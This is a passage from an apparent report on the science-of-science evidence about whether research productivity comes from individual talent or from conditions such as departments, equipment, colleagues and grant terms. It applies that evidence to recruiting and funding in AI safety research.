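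Perhaps, then, every paper is a ticket in the same lottery, and successful scientists just buy more tickets. This doesn't match the data. Physicists whose other papers are widely cited also have better best papers than such a lottery would predict. Sinatra and colleagues therefore gave each scientist a constant, *Q*:

*c*₁₀ = *Q* × *p*

Here *c*₁₀ is the number of citations a paper receives in ten years, and *p* is the project's potential, which is a matter of luck and has the same distribution for everyone. *Q* represents how well a particular scientist turns projects into papers that other people cite.

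The 2,887 physicists came from the 236,884 who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, and each had at least ten papers and had published at least once every five years. The model predicts how citations to a scientist's best paper rise with the number of papers (R² = 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and with the success of the other papers (R² = 0.99). These figures describe the average trend, and individual careers scatter widely around it. *Q* also seems stable. For 95.1 percent of the 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, *Q* differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce.

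The fitted numbers support recruiting exceptional people less strongly than this suggests. The variance of the logarithm is 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for *Q*, so stable differences between scientists account for only about 18 percent of the variation between papers. A scientist two standard deviations above the middle, roughly in the top 2 percent, would get about 2.5 times as many citations from the same project as a typical scientist. A project two standard deviations luckier than usual gets about seven times as many citations as a typical project.

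The differences do add up over a career. A physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, while an equally productive physicist with a *Q* of 10 can expect a best paper with 250. Doubling the number of papers would add seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's. If safety research is similar, getting weaker researchers to write more papers won't produce many important ones.

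A recruiter would struggle to use *Q*, though. The error in the estimate falls below 10 percent only after about 20 papers, and each paper needs ten years to collect its citations. Most applicants to AI safety fellowships have nothing like that record. A Fields medallist might, but in another subject, and the physics data don't show whether *Q* carries over to a new field. Yudkowsky doubted that the ability of Colbourn's fellows would carry over.

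### Whether Q belongs to the person

A physicist who spends 30 years in a rich department with excellent students could have a high and stable *Q* because of the department. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know where *Q* comes from, and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected a scientist's education or institution. Their sample also leaves out people who quit early, so it can't show how many potentially high-*Q* scientists never got a permanent job.

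Gelastopoulos and colleagues went further and built a model that fits the data just as well without giving scientists any lasting differences of their own. Everyone starts with the same expected result, *m*. After *n* papers, the expected result of the next one is

(*w* × *m* + *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) ÷ (*n* + *w*)

where the *y*s are the logarithms of the earlier papers' citations and *w* is the weight of the common starting point. With the variances above, *w* is 0.93 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.4. A scientist's own record therefore counts for 18 percent of the expectation after one paper and 82 percent after 20. The chance element also shrinks as the career goes on, so a lucky start has lasting effects and the scientist appears to have a stable personal factor. The model gives every possible career the same probability as the *Q* model does, which means that the impressive fit supports both equally.

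The *Q* model is simpler, so it could still be the better explanation, but if *Q* were constant, the order of a scientist's papers wouldn't matter. Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested this by shuffling each career 10,000 times. In the real careers, papers cited more than that scientist's average came in longer runs than in any of the shuffled versions. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) had already argued that *Q* explains differences between scientists but not the changes within a career. Neither result rules out talent, since talent could grow or fade.

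Citation habits might also explain part of *Q*. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) cites studies of misprints that spread from one reference list to another, which suggest that scientists copy about 80 percent of their citations from other people's papers. Copying brings more citations to papers that already have them. The simplest version of this idea contradicts the findings of Sinatra and colleagues, but an extended version can produce scientists who write one highly cited paper after another, even if all scientists have equal ability.

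Some survey evidence suggests that the person matters more than the place. *The European research elite* (2025) compared highly productive academics in 11 countries with their colleagues and found that institutional factors were weak predictors of who was in the top group. The paper favours the old "sacred spark" theory, that some people have an inner drive to do research wherever they work. But the academics described their attitudes after they had succeeded, and success may have made them keener on research.

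### Where computer scientists trained and where they work

A more direct approach is to compare similar people in different places. Way, Morgan and colleagues (*Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, 2019) did this for 2,453 professors at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They ranked departments by how well their PhD graduates did at getting faculty jobs elsewhere.

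First they paired professors who worked at similar departments but had trained at different ones. The professor with the more prestigious doctorate published no more than the other in the first five years (359 pairs), but received 301 more citations on average (129 pairs). Then they paired professors who had similar training and similar records before they were hired, but whose new departments differed in prestige. The one at the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers in five years and received 344 more citations (194 pairs).

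The advantage varied widely between pairs. The person at the better department published more in only 57.4 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The median advantage in citations was 112, about a third of the average, so a minority of pairs account for much of the average advantage.

Way and colleagues also looked for signs that prestigious departments choose or keep more productive people. Among 555 recently hired professors, those whose new department ranked ten places higher had published only 0.28 more papers in the five years before they were hired. Prestigious departments didn't lose more of their staff than others, and most new professors didn't move towards their colleagues' usual rate of publishing. They concluded by elimination that prestigious departments make people more productive.

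This conclusion depends on how well earlier papers indicate a researcher's promise. Hiring committees also consider recommendation letters, interviews and research plans, and may recognize people who are about to do well. Early publications can be a poor guide to later ones. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) found that only about a fifth of computer science professors follow the familiar pattern of a quick rise to an early peak and then a slow decline. If committees can detect promise that a publication list doesn't show, some of the 5.1 papers are due to the person rather than the place.

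### Funded juniors

If better departments do help, the most likely reason is that they have more junior researchers. Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, followed 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines at 262 American universities. They separated the papers that professors wrote with junior members of their own research groups from their other papers.

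Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in the 12 disciplines where they usually publish with their research group, compared with 1.05 in the other 13. Without the group papers, the two figures were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.78. In the disciplines with research groups, the most prestigious tenth of departments had 4.2 times as many funded graduate students and postdocs per professor as the least prestigious tenth. Individually, junior researchers at prestigious departments published hardly more than those elsewhere.

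Zhang and colleagues also compared 778 professors who changed jobs in mid-career. Three to four years later, those who moved somewhere with more funded juniors had 0.9 more people in their group, give or take 0.4, than similar professors who moved somewhere with fewer. This is the study's best causal evidence, but it concerns group size, not the number of papers. Zhang and colleagues also counted only juniors who appeared as co-authors, so a professor who publishes more can seem to have a larger group. They counted co-authors over three years to limit this problem.

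The study's figures are consistent with other causes too. Professors published 0.06 more papers a year with their research group, and 0.04 more without it, for each step up the ten prestige tiers. Having more junior researchers doesn't directly explain the increase in papers written without the group, which is two fifths of the total increase.

In the earlier model's terms, these professors still had room to supervise another junior, but supervisors in AI safety may not. If supervisors are the main constraint, as MATS found, paying for more juniors will add much less than it did in these departments. The same result should encourage anyone who wants to train research managers, because it suggests a good senior person with a funded team produces far more than the same person alone.

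### Professors who change university

In *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, Yan and Ni (2026) found that professors who move to a better department mostly don't start publishing more. They should if departments make their professors productive. The study followed 11,535 professors who moved between American universities from 2011 to 2020, along with more than 200,000 who stayed. Because professors often move while their output is already growing, Yan and Ni estimated each person's trend before the move and checked whether their output departed from it afterwards.

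Output after the move stayed within about 5 percent of the trend, and moving to a more prestigious university brought no lasting gain in papers or citations. The clearest change was that people found new co-authors. In one comparison, movers published 1.2 to 1.8 more papers a year than professors who stayed, but the increase had begun before they moved. *Career on the Move* (2014) had also found no gain from moving to an elite institution, and a modest loss from moving down.

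This is the best recent evidence against the view that place matters most. It doesn't necessarily contradict Way and colleagues, who studied people in their first faculty jobs. Someone setting up a research group may need more from a department than an established professor does. Prestige is also an imperfect measure of conditions, since a professor can move to a more famous university and get fewer students. Established professors take their grants, reputation and collaborators with them when they move, so their steady output doesn't prove that ability is responsible.

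AI safety has many newcomers and few established researchers, so the results for first jobs are more relevant to most of its recruits. Yan and Ni's results matter more for someone like Tsimerman, who already has a reputation and collaborators.

### Good departments choose good people

In *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?*, Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang concluded that elite universities pay more because they hire the most valued professors. Any comparison between departments therefore mixes a department's effect on its staff with differences in who it hired.

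Comparing people within a department doesn't separate the effect of the person from that of the place. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) reports that professors in the US who trained abroad write 0.09 more papers a year in the top 1 percent by citations. That difference almost disappears among professors of the same rank at the same university, in the same field and year, while their lead in total papers falls only from 1.13 to 0.89 a year. *Global training and the collaborative structure of elite U.S. science* (2026) takes similar results as evidence that the advantage comes mainly from where these people work.

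That may be right, but universities could produce the same pattern by hiring everyone to the same standard. If a department hired only people who could write highly cited papers, its foreign-trained and American-trained professors would look alike even if the department contributed nothing to their work. Comparing professors within the same university also controls for whatever ability got them hired there.

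More career records won't fix this, but studying events that change a scientist's surroundings for reasons unrelated to the scientist's promise would help. Examples include a colleague's sudden death or dismissal, which the next section covers.

### Computing power and AI researchers

Recent work on AI researchers has focused on computing power, which is easier to measure than supervision. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers on large general-purpose models receive more citations when their authors use more computing power. Whether the authors worked in a university or a company made no strong difference. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied papers at leading language-processing conferences and reached the more cautious conclusion in its title. Even a strong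 correlation wouldn't show that computing power leads to more citations, because successful researchers can get it more easily.

Access to computing power is unequal. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors (the chips that run most AI experiments) at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for renting more. These limits can keep researchers from running an experiment at all, however good the idea.

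Unequal access to computing power makes publications a worse measure of ability. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that reviewers expect large experiments by default, so researchers without much computing power have trouble publishing. If so, moving an average researcher from a university to an AI company could improve their publication record without improving their ideas.

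Paper counts can still be useful for AI safety experiments with an agreed goal, such as measuring how often a particular test catches a deceptive model, though they undervalue slow work like that of Wentworth's physicist. Citations arrive too late to help with most current decisions. A 2023 safety paper about GPT-4 won't have the ten-year citation count that the *Q* model needs until 2033.

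## What happens when scientists lose colleagues, equipment or contact

A fire, a purge or a sudden death can show how much a scientist's colleagues or equipment matter, provided it hits some scientists and spares others for reasons unrelated to their promise. Economists compare the two groups before and after the event:

effect = (change among those who suffered the loss) − (change among similar people who didn't)

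Subtracting the second change removes whatever would have happened anyway, such as a slowdown with age. This only works if both groups were on similar paths beforehand, which researchers can check. But the method measures losses, and losing a colleague of 20 years may hurt a scientist's work more than gaining a new one would help it.

### Dismissals and bombs

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used two such events to compare the value of scientists with the value of their laboratories. The first was the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from 1933. By 1940 German and Austrian universities had lost 15 percent of their physicists, 14 percent of their chemists and almost 19 percent of their mathematicians. The losses were very uneven, and Heidelberg, for example, dismissed 60 percent of its mathematicians and almost 10 percent of its chemists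 but no physicists.

The second event was the Allied bombing during the Second World War, which destroyed some departments and missed others. Universities were never on the target lists, and bombers aimed so badly that a 1941 raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart also hit 25 other towns and cities. Chance therefore largely determined which university buildings burned.

Losing 10 percent of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments typically differ), and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its facilities cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

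An earlier draft of the study, Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2012), followed 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at seven dates between 1926 and 1980, and counted each department's papers in leading journals around each date. To measure bomb damage, Waldinger and his assistants searched university archives for reports that departments had written when they needed money to rebuild. The average department had about ten scientists, so a 10 percent loss meant losing one person. Losing someone in the top 5 percent lowered long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations.

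The dismissals were still reducing output in 1980, whereas the bombed departments had recovered by 1961. In 1970 the bombed departments were slightly ahead of the others, perhaps because they had rebuilt with newer equipment, although that lead is statistically fragile. Waldinger estimated that by 1980 the departments affected by dismissals had lost 9,576 papers in leading journals as a result, about a third of their output. Bombing reduced output by 1,028 papers, or about 6 percent.

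This comparison supports spending on people rather than buildings less strongly than it first appears, because it partly reflects how easily a university can replace what it has lost. Universities could replace a lecture hall or a microscope once they had money and materials, and most had finished rebuilding by the end of the 1950s, but they couldn't hire another Max Born, the physicist whom Göttingen dismissed in 1933. The comparison also leaves out cost, and a tenth of a department's buildings doesn't cost the same as a tenth of its staff.

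The bomb damage may look milder than it was because the first measurement after the bombing is for 1950, when the worst disruption was over. Departments that were later bombed had also been gaining on the others between 1931 and 1940, so some of their apparent recovery may just continue that trend. Equipment probably also matters more now than it did then, since a physicist in 1930 could do important work without anything like a modern particle accelerator.

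### Why the dismissals did lasting damage

The dismissed scientists published 1,181 papers in leading journals, about an eighth of the estimated loss. Their departments also shrank, but Waldinger found that this explains only part of the rest. His earlier research makes it unlikely that losing good colleagues nearby made the remaining scientists much less productive. A more important cause was that the departments hired weaker scientists afterwards, especially where they had lost their best people. Stars had attracted other successful scientists, and without them the departments made worse appointments for decades.

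If AI safety works the same way, part of an exceptional recruit's value is in attracting other people. The illustrative model earlier in the report counted only a recruit's own output, so it may have undervalued exceptional recruits. Coefficient Giving's grant for Tsimerman's institute makes more sense as a bet that he will attract other mathematicians than as payment for his own theorems.

However, a department can gain from a star without science as a whole gaining. If a good young physicist chooses Munich over Göttingen because Göttingen has lost its stars, Munich gains the physicist Göttingen loses. Waldinger compared departments with one another, so some of the lost papers may have appeared elsewhere in Germany. Similarly, a famous recruit adds researchers to AI safety by bringing people into the field, but not by drawing them away from another safety organisation.

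Students suffered more directly than established colleagues did. In *Quality Matters* (2010), an earlier study of the same dismissals, Waldinger followed doctoral students in mathematics whose departments had lost professors. A one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 points.

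This fits the career records, in which surroundings seemed to matter most early on. Of the results on the dismissals, the one about students is the most relevant to the supervisor shortage that MATS reported. It suggests that recruiting junior researchers before good supervisors are available wastes some of the recruits' potential. Senior researchers in AI safety disagree about which topics are promising, so the benefit of a respected supervisor may be smaller there, or may depend more on having the right supervisor.

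### Equipment that nobody sells

In January 2002, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed two laboratories used for cancer-related research. The university put the cost at $4 million. One scientist thought the worst loss was genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop and might take as long to replace.

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, collected 102 such events, including fires, floods, technical failures and attacks by animal rights activists. They excluded accidents in which scientists died and those that scientists seemed to have caused through carelessness. They then matched each of 244 affected lab heads with someone at another institution who had a similar field, career stage and publication record.

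After the accidents, the affected lab heads published 16 percent fewer papers than their matches, or about 0.6 fewer a year. Weighting papers by journal standing raises the loss to 18 percent. On average, the lab heads showed no sign of recovery 20 years later. Their output of papers in the top 5 percent by quality fell most, by about twice as much as their output in the bottom half.

Several details suggest that the lost equipment caused the decline, rather than distress or a damaged reputation. Lab heads who lost less than $100,000 worth of equipment were hardly affected, and neither were people in the same departments whose own laboratories were undamaged. The decline was also much larger for papers with the lab head as last author. In most sciences, that position goes to the person who provides the laboratory and materials.

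The effect depended heavily on the kind of equipment lost. Baruffaldi and Gaessler call equipment generic if a laboratory can buy it, and specialised if scientists made it themselves for a particular line of research. Labs that lost only generic equipment published less for two years at most. The lasting declines in publishing were in labs that lost at least some specialised equipment. Most of these labs lost generic equipment too, so the study can't fully separate the effect of losing specialised equipment. But about 35 percent of the labs with damage above $100,000 lost only generic equipment, so it is unlikely that losing specialised equipment was just a sign of a bigger fire.

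Among scientists who lost specialised equipment, heads of older laboratories recovered, and they also changed their research topics the most. In very old laboratories that had lost only off-the-shelf equipment, productivity rose. Old equipment may have been keeping these scientists on subjects with few good questions left. However, a laboratory's age is an imperfect guide to the age of its equipment, and heads of older laboratories may have had more money or more helpful collaborators.

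Baruffaldi and Gaessler use a mathematical model to explain why scientists stay with an old topic. Let *K* be the specialised equipment a scientist has built for the current topic and *G* the generic equipment available. Generic equipment loses value at a rate *θ* each year, and *β* measures how strongly research output depends on specialised equipment. If *A*₁ is the productivity of the current topic and *A*₂ that of the best alternative, the scientist should switch when

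*A*₂ ÷ *A*₁ > (1 + *θK* ÷ *G*)^(*β* + 1)

With the invented values *θ* = 0.05, *K* = 10, *G* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5 to the power of 1.5, or 1.84, so a new topic has to be 84 percent more productive before it is worth starting again. If a fire destroys four fifths of the specialised equipment, *K* falls to 2 and the new topic has to be only 15 percent more productive. The fire leaves the scientist worse off, but also with less reason to stay on the old topic.

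This may be another reason why alignment researchers stay with what Wentworth considers the easy problems. A team that has spent three years building tools for one kind of experiment has a sensible reason to continue even after a somewhat better question appears, whether or not it fears the harder problem.

### Why departments recovered when lab heads didn't

The departments Waldinger studied recovered from bombing within about 16 years, while many of the lab heads never recovered from their accidents. Baruffaldi and Gaessler argue that the two results are compatible. In both cases, scientists recovered from the loss of ordinary equipment. A department can also recover by renovating or hiring new people, even if the scientists who lost their life's work never do. Fires in bombed German universities destroyed manuscripts and private libraries that professors had assembled over their careers.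 Some of those professors may never have regained their earlier productivity, but by 1961 many would have retired and been replaced by people who had lost nothing.

The accident study can't show whether people or equipment matter more, because it excluded accidents that killed scientists. The two studies suggest that losses last when money can't quickly replace what was lost, whether a leading physicist or a strain of mice. They also make it harder to separate spending on people from spending on conditions, since specialised equipment is part of a researcher's conditions but exists only because a particular researcher spent years making it.

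### When a star dies

If exceptional scientists matter as much as their advocates believe, their deaths should hold back their collaborators. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang tested this in *Superstar Extinction* (2010), a study of 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and didn't recover. The drop was larger for co-authors who worked on similar subjects, which suggests that they lost the scientists' ideas as well as their connections.

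*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined how the death of a star scientist affects everyone else in the same subfield. The study began with 12,935 elite life scientists, of whom 452 had died while still active between 1975 and 2003. It identified each scientist's small subfields with a computer program that compares papers' titles, abstracts and keywords. This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive.

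After a death, papers by the star's collaborators in these subfields fell by 20.7 percent compared with subfields that hadn't lost a star. This drop is much larger than the 5 to 8 percent in the earlier study, but it counts only papers in the star's own subfields, and some collaborators may have moved to others. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 percent. There were many more of these people, so their additional papers made up for the collaborators' decline within five years.

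The additional papers were also unusually good, if citations are a fair guide. The table shows how the number of papers by non-collaborators changed at each level of long-run citations.

| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change after a star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
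| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero, but the last three aren't.

Most of the people who wrote these papers were experienced scientists from other subfields who had done little or no work in this one. They took up the same mainstream questions with newer ideas, usually without citing the subfield's earlier papers. This gives some support to Colbourn's idea that brilliant newcomers to alignment might see the problem afresh. But the newcomers in this study were moving between areas of biology and medicine, which is a much shorter step than from number theory to AI safety.

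Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed out of a star's field while the star was alive because they were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. When the star had an above-average citation record, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent after the death. With less-cited stars the increase was about 4 percent, which could be chance. Stars didn't seem to be using official positions to exclude outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three were journal editors.

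The star's collaborators may also have kept outsiders away. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 19 percent where the collaborators held a relatively small share of the subfield's research money, and by 9 percent where they held a large share. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because the two groups of subfields may differ in other ways.

### Building a field around a few leaders

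These findings don't show that biology would be better off without its stars. After a star died, outsiders wrote more papers in the star's subfield but no more overall, because they wrote fewer elsewhere. Nobody knows what those unwritten papers would have been worth. The subfields that gained most had already been losing momentum in the star's last years, long after the discoveries that made the star famous. In the working paper that preceded the 2019 article, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". In the published article, they are more cautious and decline to draw policy conclusions.

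Even so, the study shows a drawback of relying on exceptional people that isn't visible in their output. A funder who gives a famous mathematician an institute will see the papers it produces, but will find it much harder to notice the computer scientist who had a different approach and chose to work on something else because of the institute's reputation. AI safety may be especially exposed to this problem because a few well-known people, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, have so strongly influenced what others consider important.

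Strong leaders may do less harm in a young field. Azoulay and colleagues point out that such leaders may help a new subject by getting people to agree on assumptions and methods, so that each result builds on the last. The hope of leading a field may also encourage scientists to take risks. The barriers to newcomers seemed lower in biological subfields where people agreed less about questions and methods, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. AI safety has very little agreement of this kind, so a newcomer with an unusual idea may have less to overcome.

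Waldinger's findings about German departments still apply to individual organisations. A star can help an organisation attract good people, even if the same star deters outsiders elsewhere. A funder who wants that benefit without deterring outsiders could set aside some money for newcomers and ask people outside the star's circle to judge their applications. This would cost little compared with an institute, and nobody would have to decide in advance whether the star's approach is right.

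### Meetings and corridors

Contact between disciplines was one of the conditions on the original LessWrong commenter's list. Its effects are difficult to study because scientists who want to work together usually arrange to meet. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. Researchers at Harvard Medical School who were interested in a new grant attended 90-minute sessions to exchange ideas and were assigned to rooms at random.

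Being in the same room raised the probability that two researchers would apply for a grant together by 75 percent, from 0.16 percent to 0.28 percent. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, so the same increase would produce about six extra joint applications from one evening, though these may not lead to discoveries. The effect was stronger for researchers with the same specialism, which weakens the case for relying on mixing disciplines alone.

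Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied contact that lasted much longer. Asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris forced laboratories to move around the campus as space became available. Two laboratories that ended up in the same place became 3.5 times as likely to collaborate. Most of the increase came from laboratories that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Neighbours that later had to separate collaborated no less than before, although their research interests diverged.

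Sharing a building led to more weak projects as well as more strong ones. Neighbours can try out an idea easily, so they pursue some they would have dropped if they had to cross the city, but they can also put more effort into the good ones.

The Paris results support shared offices and temporary gatherings for AI safety researchers, since collaborations can survive after everyone goes home. They are weaker evidence for moving everyone to the San Francisco Bay Area, because the Paris laboratories were already on one campus, and moving a few hundred metres doesn't require a visa or a new home. The Harvard researchers also had a grant to apply for. Introducing an AI safety researcher to a cryptographer will achieve less if neither can get money for a joint project.

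### AI safety's version of specialised equipment

None of these scientists worked on AI safety, so applying the results to its equipment is an inference. Anyone with enough money can buy the field's generic equipment, such as office space, rented graphics processors and paid access to a commercial AI model. If the results carry over, a team that loses these should recover within a couple of years once somebody pays for replacements. Until then, it may be unable to run some experiments.

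Specialised equipment would be whatever a team has made for its own research and can't buy. A group that studies deception might have trained dozens of models to hide particular kinds of behaviour, written software to test them, and learned from many failed experiments which results to trust. Another group might have a large collection of tasks and records of how skilled people performed on them. Replacing either group's work could take years, and a newcomer with the same budget wouldn't have it.

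Unlike a strain of mice, software and data are easy to copy, so a fire in an AI safety office needn't destroy anything important if the staff keep backups. The greater danger is that a project ends and nobody maintains the tools, or that a researcher leaves and the former employer keeps them. Paying teams to document and share their tools is therefore unusually attractive, because it can turn one team's specialised equipment into generic equipment for everyone else. Some tools, such as detailed tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, are too dangerous to publish and would need to be shared more restrictively.

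Access to models falls between the two kinds. Anyone can pay to use a released commercial model, but outsiders usually can't inspect its internal workings or study unreleased versions. Money alone may not be enough to get this access, because the company decides whom to trust. A researcher who moves from an AI company to a university may therefore lose something as hard to replace as the Santa Cruz strains, while keeping the same ability and colleagues. Even inside a company, researchers depend on managers to give them computing power, a problem that became public with OpenAI's Superalignment team (covered in a later section).

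The accident study also suggests that losing tools would matter less when they are obsolete. Tools built for last year's models may soon be as outdated as the equipment in the oldest laboratories, and losing them might lead a team to a better question. Funders could provide the same benefit without an accident by occasionally offering established teams money to start again on something new. A young team building up-to-date tools would benefit more from having enough time to build them.

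## How funding terms, schooling and migration rules affect research

Funders and governments decide how long grants last, who gets a good education and who may work in a country. The LessWrong commenter who considered policy more important than genius had decisions like these in mind. The best-known evidence on grants compares two ways of funding biomedical scientists in the United States.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, mostly chooses people rather than projects. Candidates send a CV and a research summary of about 3,000 words. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for a specific project, and a sample application is more than five times as long. According to a review of the evidence on the blog Nintil, HHMI renews more than 80 percent of its investigators and gives the others two years of funding to wind down. The median investigator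 keeps the support for 16 years. A standard NIH grant now runs for about five years, and its chance of renewal starts at around 30 percent.

In practice the two systems overlap. HHMI doesn't pay for everything a laboratory needs, so its investigators also apply for NIH grants. NIH reviewers may also favour a famous applicant regardless of the project.

### Why tolerating failure might help

Economists theorize that funders who punish early failure give scientists a reason to stay with methods they know, because new ideas usually produce nothing at first.

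Suppose that a scientist has two funding periods. With a familiar method she writes two good papers in each, or four in total. A new idea would take up the whole first period and produce no papers in it. It has a 30 percent chance of working, in which case she writes ten good papers in the second period. If it fails, she returns to the familiar method and writes two. With funding guaranteed for both periods, the new idea is the better choice:

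0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 good papers

If the funder drops anyone whose first period fails, she can expect only 0.3 × 10 = 3 good papers from the new idea, so the familiar method is the better choice. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same scientist can take risks with one funder and avoid them with another. The theory also makes a testable prediction that scientists with tolerant funders will have more great successes and more failures.

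In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested this by comparing 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. Azoulay and Graff Zivin also worked on the studies of star scientists who died.

HHMI's appointees had better records than the prize winners from the start, so the study first estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from past NIH funding, career age, gender, degree, type of laboratory and the number of high-impact papers from their own laboratory. It then gave more weight to prize winners who more closely resembled HHMI appointees. Finally, it made the same before-and-after comparison as the research on laboratory fires.

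In the preferred estimates, HHMI investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their research topics changed more, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

### Objections to the HHMI study

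HHMI may have picked people who were about to do brilliant work anyway. The weighting can correct only for differences the study measured, but HHMI's judges also interviewed candidates and read their research plans. As Nintil points out, the statistical model of who gets appointed explains only 16 percent of the variation. Some of the rest surely reflects the judges' views of qualities that don't appear in a publication record.

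The unadjusted figures show how far ahead HHMI's scientists already were. Each number in the table, which uses Nintil's calculations, is the HHMI average divided by the prize winners' average.

| Measure | Before the appointment | By the end of the career |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Papers in the top 5 percent by citations | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| Papers in the top 1 percent by citations | 2.28 | 2.65 |
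| NIH funding | 1.35 | 0.82 |

The lead grew after the appointments, but most of it existed before them. Career totals include the early papers, so the last column probably understates how far the groups diverged afterwards. The fall in NIH funding suggests that HHMI's money partly replaced other grants.

Nintil compares the problem to choosing fund managers by their last five years of returns. Good managers and lucky ones have similar records, but only the good ones keep performing well. If HHMI's judges could spot the good researchers, weighting the prize winners to have similar records would bring in more of the lucky ones, and their later decline would make HHMI's funding look more effective than it was. The prize winners' output of top papers did fall, and the study doesn't explain why.

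The estimate also depends on the method. Azoulay and colleagues get the 96 percent from a technique that they admit is more easily distorted by trends from before the appointments. Their other technique gives 43 percent, which would still be a very good gain from a change of contract.

Azoulay and colleagues answered some of this. Universities could nominate only a few candidates, so adventurous scientists couldn't put themselves forward. (HHMI has since opened its competition to direct applications.) The two groups had also worked on similarly novel topics before the appointments, and similar judges had chosen both. Their best argument was that a funder that only picked scientists who were already going to succeed shouldn't get more flops. But somebody who publishes 39 percent more papers of every kind will also publish more bad ones, so the 35 percent increase in flops could have happened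 without scientists taking more risks. Azoulay and colleagues accepted that judges might be skilled at finding people who were about to break new ground.

Even if the appointments caused the whole gain, it may not have come from the long contracts. HHMI support is also worth about $1 million a year, and the HHMI title probably helps a laboratory attract good students. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) think it is hard to attribute the results to any one feature of the awards or to know how widely they apply. Azoulay himself has said it isn't clear how far the model can scale beyond the narrow elite that HHMI supports, currently about 250 scientists.

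Both sides of the AI safety dispute can cite HHMI as evidence, because it chooses people who have already had a big success without their mentors and then gives them unusual freedom. The study can't show how the same freedom would affect a typical researcher, or a newcomer whose promise nobody can yet judge. It does suggest that funders who want exceptional people should also think hard about the contracts they offer.

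### Better papers or more of them

The NIH has a similar scheme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which gives about $700,000 a year for five years. An evaluation of the 35 scientists who won it between 2004 and 2006 had a better comparison group than the HHMI study, because it included finalists who narrowly missed out. As part of the evaluation, 94 experts rated 1,923 papers. On Nintil's reading of the results, Pioneers ranked roughly level with HHMI investigators, followed by the finalists, then NIH grantees with similar records, then randomly selected grantees.

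The Pioneers did much worse on value for money. They published fewer than 300 papers between them, while random sets of ordinary NIH grants costing the same produced about twice as many, usually with more citations in total. The Pioneers' advantage was in their best papers, so the choice between the two kinds of funding depends on whether small results add up. The evaluation didn't include a calculation of top papers per dollar.

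According to an earlier evaluation of the same award, about 80 percent of rejected applicants did at least part of the research anyway, using other grants or no funding at all, and 24 percent did all of it. The award therefore made much less difference than its winners' achievements alone would suggest. A grant may make more difference in AI safety, where rejected applicants have fewer other funders to turn to than American biologists do.

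Nobody has a clean comparison of the two approaches. Canada spent about $100 million a year on seven-year grants to individual researchers, then closed the scheme, partly because it distributed money unequally between men and women and between institutions. Nintil found no analysis of whether the scheme had led to better science.

A 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues supports the opposite of HHMI's approach. It implies that a funder who wants breakthroughs should start many projects and quickly stop those that show little promise. The model assumes that the projects already exist. Nintil replies that scientists decide what to propose after seeing the terms, so a funder who stops projects early may never receive proposals for slow, ambitious ones. Wentworth's story about Alice and Bob is a version of Nintil's argument.

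### What researchers would do with more time

Myers and Tham avoided the selection problem by asking about hypothetical grants. They surveyed professors at the 150 American institutions that receive the most research money. Each professor read about a grant of random size and length, up to $2 million and ten years, and said how it would change their work. The options included taking more risk, working faster, moving further from current topics, expanding current projects and making results more reliable.

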